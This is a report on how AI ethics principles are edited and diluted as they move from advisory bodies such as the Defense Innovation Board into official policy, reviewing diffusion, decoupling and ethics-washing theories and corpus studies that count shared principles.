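# How AI ethics principles change as they move from advisory bodies into official policy

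## What AI ethics principles are and how they become policy

AI ethics principles are short statements of the values or rules that an organisation says its artificial intelligence should follow, for example that it should treat people fairly or that a human should be accountable for what it does. A published list of these principles is called a principle set. Governments, armed forces, international bodies and companies have issued hundreds of principle sets since about 2016. In many cases, outside experts wrote the first version and officials then changed it.

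A one-word difference in the US military's AI principles shows how principles can change as they become policy. In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* recommended that the US Department of Defense take deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias in its AI systems. In February 2020, the department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* promised deliberate steps to "minimize" it, which means accepting that some bias will remain rather than aiming for none. It is much harder to establish whether this difference changed anything a programme manager in the department later did. For every set of principles that an authority took from its advisers and altered, it is similarly unclear whether the final text placed real duties on anyone or mainly won approval for the body that published it.

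### Who writes principle sets

A typical principle set has five to ten headings with a sentence or two under each. The Pentagon's headings are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Other sets cover similar topics in different words.

*What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 AI ethics documents, 50 from public bodies, 20 from companies and 18 from non-governmental organisations. These counts do not show who drafted the documents. Public authorities often ask an advisory body to do the drafting. An advisory body is a board or expert group that can recommend text but cannot make it binding. Examples in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) include the High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission, an advisory council in Singapore, and the expert group of the Organisation for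 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries are mostly wealthy democracies.

These writers differ in how much power they have to put their principles into effect. An expert board can write boldly because it will not have to carry out what it proposes. A ministry can bind its own staff, so its lawyers check the wording closely. An international body needs the consent of its member governments, which favours wording that all of them can accept. A company drafts and adopts its own principles, and can withdraw them as easily as it published them. Non-governmental organisations mostly try to influence the others from outside.

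### Why sets multiplied between 2017 and 2021

The number of new AI ethics guidelines rose and peaked quickly. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guidelines from 37 countries and dated 129 of them to 2017–2019, including 61 to 2018 alone. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the Asilomar AI Principles. That same year, Japan's communications ministry issued principles for AI research, and the London laboratory DeepMind issued principles for its ethics unit. Google, Microsoft and Sony followed in 2018. By December 2018 an early comparison, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), covered 27 proposals.

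From 2019 the most prominent new sets of AI ethics principles came from governments and international bodies. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines in April 2019, and the OECD's member governments adopted theirs in May. The Pentagon adopted its set in 2020. The US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued ten principles for regulators in 2020, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, agreed on ten in 2021 (both dates are from *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students*). The World Health Organization endorsed six principles for AI in health in 2021, according to *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*. In a search of 2020 news for *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 21% of the coverage of AI ethics was about ethics guidance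 and frameworks, more than any other topic.

Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals helped to start the wave of AI ethics principles. In 2016 journalists showed that COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, wrongly rated black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal data without consent to target political advertising. Sets of principles were already appearing in 2017, so the two 2018 scandals cannot have started the wave, though they may have contributed to its peak. Corrêa and colleagues also count the growth in AI investment throughout the period as a possible cause.

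Schiff and colleagues proposed six motives for issuing documents on AI ethics. An organisation may want to do good, gain a competitive advantage, plan its own internal changes, influence events outside (as when companies adopt a voluntary code to head off a stricter law), look responsible, or look like a leader. Mexico, for example, boasts in its strategy that it was among the first ten countries to deliver one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no systematic way to tell real motives from stated ones, so their list describes possible motives and cannot establish which of them moved a particular issuer. Critics are less cautious about companies. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) accuses technology firms of ethics washing, which means publishing principles mainly to look responsible while carrying on much as before.

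### The route from adviser to policy

Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles* that there is no uniform process for turning an idea into working regulation. Still, public authorities that use advisers tend to follow a similar series of steps, and the Pentagon left a public record of nearly all of them.

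The process begins when an authority gives an advisory body a mandate, which sets the subject of the principles and often what they may not cover. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board in 2018 to propose ethics principles for AI in both combat and non-combat work. The board wrote in its conclusion that it had not designed the principles to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities. Advisers who accept such a limit exclude some possible rules before they start drafting, so comparing their draft with the adopted text will not reveal those rules.

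The advisory body then drafts the principles and consults on them, and outsiders have their best chance to influence the wording at this step. The board took 15 months. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, received almost 200 pages of public comments, and drew on more than 100 experts, including retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also put the draft through a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a plan to find its weak points. The Pentagon also formed a working group of its own officials and officials from partner nations to help the board gather information.

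Advisers lose control of their principles once they deliver them. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reports that the 16-member Defense Innovation Board voted for its text at a public meeting in Washington. The board unveiled the principles at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. It also made twelve recommendations for putting the five principles into practice, and noted that the department alone would decide what to do with them. Under a U.S. Code rule that dates back to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, advisory committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and only the President or a federal officer may decide policy.

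Next, officials and their lawyers edit the principles for legal and political reasons, mostly out of public view. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said lawyers had made most of the wording changes to suit the department. He said the result kept the "spirit and intent" of the board's advice. Outsiders can compare the text before and after this step, but they seldom learn who asked for a given change or why.

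An authority adopts a set of principles when it makes them its own official policy. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted the Pentagon's set on 21 February 2020, about 16 weeks after the board's vote, and the department announced the adoption three days later. The principles had no authority over Pentagon staff until Esper adopted them.

Once principles are adopted, engineers still need implementing guidance to tell them what to build or test. While the board's proposal was waiting for a decision, Morgan Dwyer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, asked in *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* whether software teams should treat the principles as strict requirements or as flexible features, and who would have the power to settle trade-offs between them and other goals, such as speed. In May 2021, 15 months after adoption, the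 Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021) putting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in charge of coordination and giving a long list of offices 14 days to name representatives to a working council. The council had 90 days from the date of the memorandum to produce a first plan and 150 to produce a final one. Mid-level officials write plans of this kind, and they can give a vague principle a precise meaning or leave it vague.

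Auditors from outside the chain of command can write findings and recommendations, but they cannot rewrite the principles themselves. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon carries out and oversees its guidance on responsible AI. The authority that sets the policy can change it without consulting its advisers again. In January 2026, for example, the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that gives priority to speed.

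### What an edit can do to a principle

A mutation is any change in the wording, scope or meaning of a principle as it passes from one body to another. Dilution is a mutation that lowers what the text requires of someone or makes a breach harder to show. An invented case makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that a city's housing office uses software to rank applicants for subsidised flats, and that a panel of experts proposes this principle:

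> The director of housing will have an outside firm test the ranking software every year for differences in error rates between ethnic groups, will publish the results, and will switch the software off if the gap exceeds five percentage points.

The city council adopts this one instead:

> The city will take appropriate steps to promote fairness in its use of AI.

A resident could prove a breach of the panel's version by showing that no test took place, or that the gap was seven points and the software kept running. A breach of the council's version would be hard to prove, since one afternoon seminar for staff might count as an appropriate step. Both versions are about fairness, so a researcher who recorded only which topics appeared would score them the same.

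The panel's sentence comes close to an operational commitment, which is a duty with a named owner, resources, a check on whether it is done and a consequence if it is not. The director is the owner, the yearly test is the check, and the consequence of a bad result is that the city loses the use of its software. But the sentence provides no money, and the duty may lapse if the council gives the director no budget for the outside firm. The Pentagon's 2021 memorandum names a coordinator and sets firm deadlines for plans, but it has no penalty for an office that misses them.

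Edits can also strengthen a text. If the council had kept the panel's sentence and added a test after every major software update, its version would have demanded more than the experts asked for. Shanahan made a similar claim about the Pentagon's "traceable" principle. The board had wanted "technical experts" to understand the department's AI systems, while the adopted text extends this to "relevant personnel", which Shanahan called broader. The new wording does cover more people, but someone still has to decide who is relevant, so it is not always obvious whether an edit strengthens or weakens a principle, even when both texts are public.

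A policy with weaker wording is not always worse. An agency that promises something it cannot deliver, such as AI that never makes a mistake, may stop taking any of its principles seriously, and a modest promise that staff keep could protect people better. Judging whether weaker wording has made a policy better or worse requires evidence of how the agency behaves, in addition to the policy's wording.

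### The cases and the kinds of evidence

Eight cases offer texts to compare. The Pentagon's is the simplest, because the board's version and the adopted version have the same five headings. NATO adopted its own principles for military AI in 2021. At the OECD, an expert group drafted the principles and member governments agreed the final text. The European Union went furthest towards law. Its expert group began work in 2018, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* recounts how Data61, the data research arm of Australia's national science agency, led work on a framework that came out in April 2019 and that the federal government later adopted. India's work started with a discussion paper on national AI strategy from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. For US civilian agencies, the main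 text is the Office of Management and Budget's 2020 guidance. Google, which published its principles in 2018, both writes and adopts its own.

Researchers have studied these changes in several ways. Political scientists and sociologists offer theories of why organisations copy one another's policies and how those policies change in the process. Others count principles across large collections of documents, as in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which covers 74 national strategies. On a smaller scale, researchers using paired-text comparison compare an adviser's draft with the adopted version and classify every edit. Interviews, such as those Weichert and colleagues held with 15 policy experts, record how people who work with the principles understand them. Experiments test whether reading a principle changes people's decisions.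 Auditors go into an organisation and check whether its staff followed the principles.

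## Theories of why principles spread and change

Most theories of how policies spread are older than AI ethics. Political scientists developed them to explain the spread of policies such as smoking bans and privatisation, and sociologists used them to explain why schools, hospitals and firms look alike. They are useful for studying AI principles because similar documents can have very different causes, and the cause affects whether anyone is likely to act on the document. For example, a ministry that borrows a rule because it worked abroad has a reason to carry it out, while one that borrows the rule to look modern may do no more than publish it.

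### How one government's choice affects another's

Policy diffusion occurs when one authority's choice of policy affects the choices of others. *Transnational diffusion*, a handbook chapter by the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi, describes a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence between governments. Similar policies alone therefore do not prove diffusion. Two governments may publish similar AI principles in the same month because both reacted to the same scandal, without either influencing the other.

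*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) proposed four theories of how earlier policy choices affect later ones: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) compared the same four, calling emulation "social construction".

Officials learn when they base a decision on the results of another government's policy, and emulate when they copy a government because of who it is. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), which calls emulation "imitation", illustrates the difference with two childhood examples. A child who avoids a stove after seeing someone get burned on it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did wants to be like him.

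Suppose a health ministry reads that a neighbouring country made hospitals test their triage software for bias every year, and that the gap in error rates between ethnic groups then shrank. If the ministry copies the testing rule and leaves out the parts of the policy that made no difference, it has learned from its neighbour. Authorities could hardly have learned this way during the wave of 2017 to 2021, because the oldest sets of principles were only a few years old and had few measured results. They could still learn about the politics, for instance that publishing principles earned praise and provoked little opposition. Shipan and Volden count this as learning too, but warn that when there is little evidence of success, it is hard to tell what later adopters learned from earlier ones.

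In emulation, smaller countries copy larger powers. A small country might copy the headings of its AI principles from the European Commission's expert group, including some that matter little to its own economy, and launch them at a conference. Mexico may have had a similar concern for its standing among other countries when it boasted about how early it delivered its AI strategy.

Competition influences policy through economic incentives. A city may delay banning smoking in restaurants until the next town does, for fear of losing diners. Governments can also gain by matching their neighbours, as when they agree on common standards for infrastructure. A government that hopes to attract AI companies might change "must" to "should" in its principles, so that its text is no stricter than its rivals'. Allied armed forces might instead align their principles so that they can share systems and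 data. Competition can therefore push wording in either direction, depending on whether being different is a disadvantage.

Coercion requires someone with power over the adopter. When the US federal government threatened to withhold highway money, states lowered their speed limits and raised their drinking ages. Higher levels of government can also block policies, as when many US states passed laws that stopped cities from restricting smoking more tightly than the state did. Shipan and Volden describe these laws as a deliberate strategy of the tobacco industry. For AI, a development bank could make a loan conditional on the borrower having an AI ethics policy, or a national parliament could forbid cities to write stricter rules than its own. Coercion is harder with voluntary principles than with binding law, though a powerful ally's expectations can come close to it.

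Shipan and Volden tested four mechanisms (learning, imitation, economic competition and coercion) on three kinds of anti-smoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the same state had already adopted a policy, and imitation by whether a city's nearest larger neighbour had adopted it. They found evidence for all four mechanisms, but the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Large cities learned more, worried less about losing business and imitated less, while small cities were the most exposed to pressure from their state governments.

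Studies of economic policy found less evidence of learning. In the conclusion to a book on the subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation, and judged that textbook learning demands more information and inference than governments can manage. The findings may differ because some policies have effects that are easier to judge. By the end of the smoking study, researchers had measured smoking rates and restaurant takings, so city councils had results to consult. The effects of privatisation were harder to judge, as Garrett and colleagues acknowledge, and the effects of a sentence about fairness in AI are harder still. This makes emulation the more likely explanation for much of the early wave of AI principles, though nobody has shown this with the kind of evidence Shipan and Volden had for smoking policy.

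All of these mechanisms tend to make a policy more common as others adopt it, so they are hard to tell apart. Shipan and Volden point out that a smoking ban in the next city offers a lesson, changes the local economy and sets an example all at once. A yearly rise in new AI guidelines therefore fits several explanations. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know what each adopter wrote, when it wrote it and what it spent.

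### Why organisations in one field grow alike

Diffusion research usually follows one policy from place to place. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked more broadly why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other in so many ways. They saw a paradox in organisations becoming more alike even though each changes for sensible reasons of its own. They called this process isomorphism and described three processes behind it, which Endacott and Leonardi summarise briefly in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*.

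Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and pressure to meet cultural expectations. The term covers much milder pressure than "coercion" does in diffusion theory. If members of parliament keep asking a ministry why it has no AI principles, the ministry will probably write some, even though no law requires it to.

Mimetic isomorphism happens when organisations copy each other to cope with uncertainty. For example, an official whose minister has asked for a policy on "responsible AI" by the end of the month may not know what the phrase requires. The quickest safe answer is to use the headings that several published sets of principles share. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where goals are ambiguous and where people do not understand which methods produce which results, and both conditions apply to AI ethics.

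Normative isomorphism works through professions, as people with the same training bring the same ideas to every organisation that employs or consults them. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) traces one such path from medical ethics, whose four classic principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A review by AI4People, a European initiative, found that AI guidelines were settling on a very similar set, and the European Commission's expert group then proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi discloses that he designed and led AI4People and was also a member of the Commission's group. Two texts can be alike because the same person worked on both, even if neither institution studied the other.

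If these processes were strong, sets of AI principles should share most of their topics, and researchers have tested this by counting topics across large collections of documents. These counts compare only the topics, so two armies with the same five headings would look alike even if one tested every system and the other tested none. An older theory in sociology explains why such a gap between written principles and practice might be normal.

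### Ceremony and decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's "formal structure", which is its departments, job titles, stated goals and policies on paper, from what its people do day to day. Earlier theorists had assumed that organisations develop formal structure because it coordinates work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that much of it exists because society regards it as proper. They used the word "myths" for the beliefs behind it, which people take for granted, about what a sound organisation has, whether or not those things help with its work.

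Conforming to these myths earns an organisation legitimacy, the general belief that its conduct is proper. Legitimacy brings money and a better chance of survival. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, a university hires a Nobel Prize winner, whose fame may attract grants and better students, but the university gets less teaching for each dollar it spends. They argue that safety offices and environmental programmes spread in a similar way, as these issues enter laws and public opinion. Offices for responsible AI fit the same pattern.

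A general rule can conflict with the needs of a particular job. Meyer and Rowan discuss four ways an organisation could respond, and find a drawback in each. It could refuse to conform, but it would lose support. It could also cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its official structure does not fit the work, or promise to reform. A promise of reform implies that the present structure is not legitimate. Most organisations instead keep the structure but let the work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

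They listed the habits that make decoupling possible. Managers make goals "ambiguous or vacuous", neglect implementation, turn inspection into a ceremony and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. People inside and outside the organisation help by assuming good faith and not looking too closely.

Vague AI principles can therefore be useful to the body that adopts them. The invented city council that promised "appropriate steps" towards fairness, for instance, never has to choose between its principles and its software. A decoupled agency would also be expected to report how many staff took a course in AI ethics but keep no record of how many systems it changed or cancelled as a result. Meyer and Rowan concluded that organisations in one industry tend to look alike on paper but can differ greatly in practice,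 so even a near-perfect match between two countries' principles is weak evidence of how either uses AI.

Meyer and Rowan did not expect every organization to decouple its official procedures from its actual practice. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject a bad one, so a car maker has to keep its practice close to its procedures. A school's results are much harder to judge, so its practice can stray further. Their theory therefore allows principles in the same set to fare differently. It implies that an armed force would take more care over the reliability of its AI than over bias, since a system that misses its target embarrasses people quickly, while bias may show up only in statistics that nobody has gathered.

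Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell updated the theory in 2012, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They argued that demands for accountability and transparency had grown, and that organisations were under increasing pressure to do what their policies said. Doing so closes the gap between policy and practice but may leave a gap between practice and purpose, because staff can faithfully follow a policy that does little to achieve its aim. Bromley and Powell call the first gap "policy–practice decoupling" and the second "means–ends decoupling", terms that Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) also use in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*

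Suppose an agency requires every team buying AI to complete a 40-question ethics form and have a manager sign it. Every team complies, but nobody has checked whether systems with completed forms harm fewer people than systems without them. An auditor who asks whether staff follow the policy will find that they do, so this gap between means and ends can easily escape notice. Research on sustainability standards suggests that such gaps are most common in fields where outsiders struggle to see what organisations do, link it to results and measure those results, as is the case with much AI. Even an operational commitment therefore protects people only if its check measures something that matters to them.

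A gap between policy and practice can arise without any intent to deceive. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. The companies faced identical pressures but differed in how and why their practices departed from their policies. Where managers knew much more than outsiders could, the gap tended to be intentional and to serve the managers' interests. Where outside groups wanted conflicting things, managers often disagreed about what to do, and the gap came from their confusion. Government bodies adopting AI principles can expect both conditions, because outsiders cannot see into their systems and the public wants safety, fairness, low cost and speed at once.

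### When the content changes on the way

The theories so far mostly explain whether an organisation adopts a policy and then follows it, and they treat the policy itself as fixed. But the Pentagon's lawyers changed "avoid" to "minimize" before there was a policy to follow. Scholars in international relations, policy studies and geography have tried to explain such changes.

Amitav Acharya, who studies international relations in Asia, uses the term localisation for the process in which local leaders rebuild a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and practices. They accept the norm if they can make it fit. Acharya compared two ideas that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first was that states become safer by discussing security with their rivals. Members adapted it to ASEAN's habit of informal consultation, and it led to a new regional forum.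 The second would have allowed members to comment on and intervene in each other's internal troubles. It clashed with ASEAN's long-standing rule of non-interference and failed.

If localisation theory is right, a defence ministry should easily accept a principle that someone must be responsible for each AI system, because a chain of command already works that way. It should find it much harder to accept that civilians affected by a system are entitled to an explanation. Any changes it makes should bring the text closer to its existing rules, and these changes may or may not weaken the text. "Minimize" may have appealed to the Pentagon's lawyers because it matched what they thought the department could lawfully promise, but it also demanded less of the department. Localisation and dilution can happen in the same edit, so finding one does not rule out the other.

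Diane Stone, a scholar of public policy, describes the process as translation. Much of it happens between governments, in international organisations, consultancies, foundations and think tanks, where people interpret a policy for an audience that has never seen it in practice. They combine parts of several models and leave out what that audience will not understand or want. Stone also distinguishes the transfer of ideas and norms from the transfer of laws, institutions and tools, which spread less easily. This helps explain why a country can adopt a heading such as "accountability" from another without the regulator or court that enforced it there.

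The geographers Jamie Peck and Nik Theodore use the word "mutation" for the way policies change as they spread. In their account, policies usually travel in pieces, which change as they move and alter the expectations of later adopters. One of their cases is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre introduced it in 1989 under the left-wing Workers' Party, as a way to shift money and power towards poorer districts. As international agencies and consultants promoted it elsewhere, it lost much of its political purpose and increasingly became a technique for good administration, often with small sums at stake. This report uses "mutation" more broadly than Peck and Theodore do, to include even a one-word edit to an AI principle.

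Theories of translation and localisation treat the adopter as an author with its own purposes, not a copyist, so the interesting evidence is how the adopted text differs from the original and why. They also do not assume that a changed principle has failed, since a principle that nobody adapted to local law might be one that nobody intended to use. Both theories can explain too much, because almost any difference between two texts will count as translation after the fact. Localisation is easier to test, because a researcher can list an authority's existing commitments beforehand and predict which principles it will resist.

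### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of AI ethics argue that organizations adopt principles so that they can avoid changing their conduct. Ben Wagner, who studies the governance of technology, argued in 2018 that ethics was becoming a new form of industry self-regulation and a way to escape real rules. Companies could also pick whichever of the many frameworks suited them. Wagner called for safeguards such as outside participation and independent oversight, and for a guarantee that ethics would not replace human rights.

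By 2019, Floridi had named several ways organisations misuse ethics. Ethics shopping means choosing principles to fit what an organisation already does. Bluewashing means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. Ethics lobbying means using talk of ethics to delay or avoid legislation. A critic can support a claim of bluewashing by comparing a firm's statements with its products, but a claim of ethics lobbying requires evidence of what lawmakers heard and did.

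Mittelstadt gives the most developed version of the argument. A developer who signs a code with no clear, enforceable obligations gives up nothing and can immediately gain trust and reputation. Such declarations also give lawmakers a reason not to write new rules. So developers have an incentive to sign even if they don't intend to change anything, and signing is little evidence that a developer is sincere.

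Mittelstadt adds that vague words hide real disagreement. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, software that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists judged it by its errors, which fell unequally on black and white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. Researchers later proved that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction, no score can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. A principle that requires AI to be "fair" leaves the choice between these standards to whoever builds the system.

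Medical principles are just as general as AI principles, yet they do influence doctors. Mittelstadt's explanation is that AI development lacks what makes medical principles work. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a legal duty of loyalty. Their profession can draw specific norms from a long history of failures and reforms. It also has tested methods for putting principles into practice, and it can take away a doctor's licence. A software engineer thrown out of a professional body can carry on working. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that the mere existence of a code of conduct had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

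One counterargument is that vague agreement can be a first step. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that people often agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires, and that constitutions depend on such agreements. Courts and legislatures then supply the details over many years. A government that insisted on fully defining fairness before saying anything about it would probably have said nothing yet.

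Floridi accepts this reply for some documents and rejects it for others. He distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding frameworks preceded the European Union's data protection law, and the EU AI Act drew on the work of AI4People and the Commission's expert group. Floridi's role in both groups is a reason for some caution about the AI Act example, but Europe's AI principles did come five years before its AI law. The principles therefore did not prevent legislation there, though this sequence does not show that they caused it.

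To tell the types apart while a text is still in draft, Floridi suggests four indicators:

- The text has a sunset clause or a date for review.
- Its authors present it as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for rules, though even one with all four may come to nothing if political support collapses. Floridi concludes from this test that most prominent international declarations are substitutes, including those from UNESCO and from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Only the OECD's principles arguably pass, because the organisation has its members review one another.

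Floridi also argues that each new declaration without enforcement makes the next less believable, much as printing money lowers the value of a banknote. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration in early 2026. Floridi says that proof that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would refute his argument.

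Another reply is that critics can hold governments and companies to the principles they publish. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, largely because it wanted other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders. The text also contained human rights promises that no court could enforce. Within two years dissidents had formed the Moscow Helsinki Group and, in Czechoslovakia, Charter 77. Both used the promises, which their governments could not easily disown, to document abuses. A company's promises can have legal weight. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive business practice.

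This kind of accountability works only if someone can show a breach. Soviet dissidents could point to a named prisoner, but critics of a city that has pledged "appropriate steps" have very little to point to. The replies to the ethics-washing charge are therefore much stronger for specific principles than for vague ones, and diluting a principle does practical harm even if nobody enforces the text at first. Critics also need an audience that cares, and the organisation can withdraw the text.

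### What each explanation predicts

Organisations can publish identical principles for sincere or cynical reasons. Motives are hard to observe, but organisations with different motives should do different things before and after publication. The table below compares four explanations. It omits coercion and competition because they leave more direct evidence, such as a loan condition or a lobbyist's warning about lost investment.

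Emulation and legitimacy-seeking are easy to confuse. An emulator wants to resemble a particular body and will stay close to its text. An organisation seeking legitimacy wants the approval of an audience, such as voters, employees, allies or customers, and can write something original if that pleases them. Genuine commitment means that the organisation's leaders would keep the principle even if it caused a real setback, such as a delayed project.

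The column on the audience for ethics is the most revealing because it describes what happens when approval no longer brings benefits, as can occur after a change of government or a fall in public interest. Even then, a surviving text proves little about commitment to the principles, since leaving a page online takes no effort. Continued funding and staffing are better evidence.

The predictions describe pure types, but real organisations mix them. An ethics team may be sincere while the executives who fund it want good publicity. A committed agency with no budget will look much like an insincere one, as would the companies that Crilly and colleagues found muddling through. One row therefore rarely explains a case, and a match on several columns is stronger evidence than a match on wording alone.

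| Explanation | Wording | Timing | Budget | Owner | When the audience for ethics loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Keeps the parts that worked elsewhere and adapts them to local needs | After earlier adopters have results to study | Pays for the methods that worked and for measuring their effects | The unit that builds or runs the systems | Little changes until new evidence shows that a rule fails |
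| Emulation | Stays close to the text of an admired body, even where it fits badly | Soon after the admired body acts | Covers little beyond drafting and publication | Often a strategy or international office | The text lasts as long as the admired body keeps its own |
| Legitimacy seeking | Broad, agreeable and hard to breach | After a scandal, before a summit or when a law threatens | Goes to events, publicity and training, with little for testing | A public affairs team, or a board that cannot stop a project | Staff stop using the text, or leaders rewrite it for a new audience |
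| Genuine commitment | Specific enough for an outsider to show a breach | Can come without outside pressure, often after internal trials | Recurs each year and competes with other goals | A named official who can delay or stop a project | Spending and checks continue, even at some cost |

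## Studies that count principles across many documents

If organisations do copy one another, their AI principles should overlap. Researchers check this with corpus studies. They gather a body of documents (a corpus), list codes (labels such as "privacy" or "fairness"), mark which codes apply to each document and add up the marks. Nearly all of these studies find a large overlap in topics, but they differ over how large it is, and few can explain where it came from.

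### How researchers build the count

Jobin and colleagues carried out one of the most widely cited corpus studies in 2019. No library catalogue lists AI ethics guidelines, so they started from four web pages that linked to them, which gave them 27 usable documents. Six Google searches, for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28. They found 17 more by following references from one document to the next, and another 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

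One researcher attached 3,457 codes to the texts, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these into 11 categories. Some categories are much wider than others. "Justice and fairness" includes equality, diversity, access to data and the right to appeal against a decision, while "trust" covers only trust. A wide category matches more documents, so its high count partly reflects how the researchers drew its boundaries.

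No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. Dignity appeared in 13 documents and solidarity in six.

In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society found eight recurring themes in 36 documents. *Ethics Without Teeth* (2026), a study of AI declarations that also reviews earlier counts, gives the percentages. Five of the eight themes roughly match the five most common principles in the 2019 study.

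| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

Fjeld's other three themes were professional responsibility (78%), human control of technology (69%) and the promotion of human values (69%).

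Fairness and transparency are among the most common principles in both studies, but the results for privacy differ sharply. Privacy appears in barely half the documents in one corpus and nearly all in the other. Thilo Hagendorff found it in roughly 80% of the 22 guidelines he reviewed. The researchers chose different documents and defined their categories differently, so no single figure measures worldwide agreement on privacy.

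### Which documents get in

A corpus study counts each document equally, whoever wrote it. In Jobin and colleagues' collection, a statement by the leaders of the G7 countries counts as much as the ethics policy of an Icelandic research institute. Some organisations are counted more than once. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, has three annual reports in the collection, and the engineers' association IEEE has two versions of the same text. The collection also includes a report on malicious uses of AI, which analyses threats and is not a list of principles in the usual sense.

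The team also limited its sample by language, accepting only documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and warned that its method may have favoured English. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of the 84 documents. No document came from China or from an individual African or South American country. The "global convergence" the team described was therefore mostly agreement among rich countries, which it said were shaping the debate more than others.

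Broader collections, such as the one Corrêa and colleagues gathered in five languages, show more variety. According to *Ethics Without Teeth*, the top five principles were much the same in North America and Europe, but Asian documents gave unusual weight to doing good and avoiding harm (74%) and to accountability (70%). Priorities also varied by type of author. Governments most often named transparency (89.5%), companies reliability (87.5%) and civil society groups fairness (88.2%). A corpus with many companies will therefore produce a different ranking from one made up of ministries, even if neither group has changed its views.

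### One heading, several demands

Jobin and colleagues also read the passages they had counted and found that documents with the same heading often recommended different things. Under transparency, some called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose a system's limitations, how it used data, or how much money had been invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits of systems and their records, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

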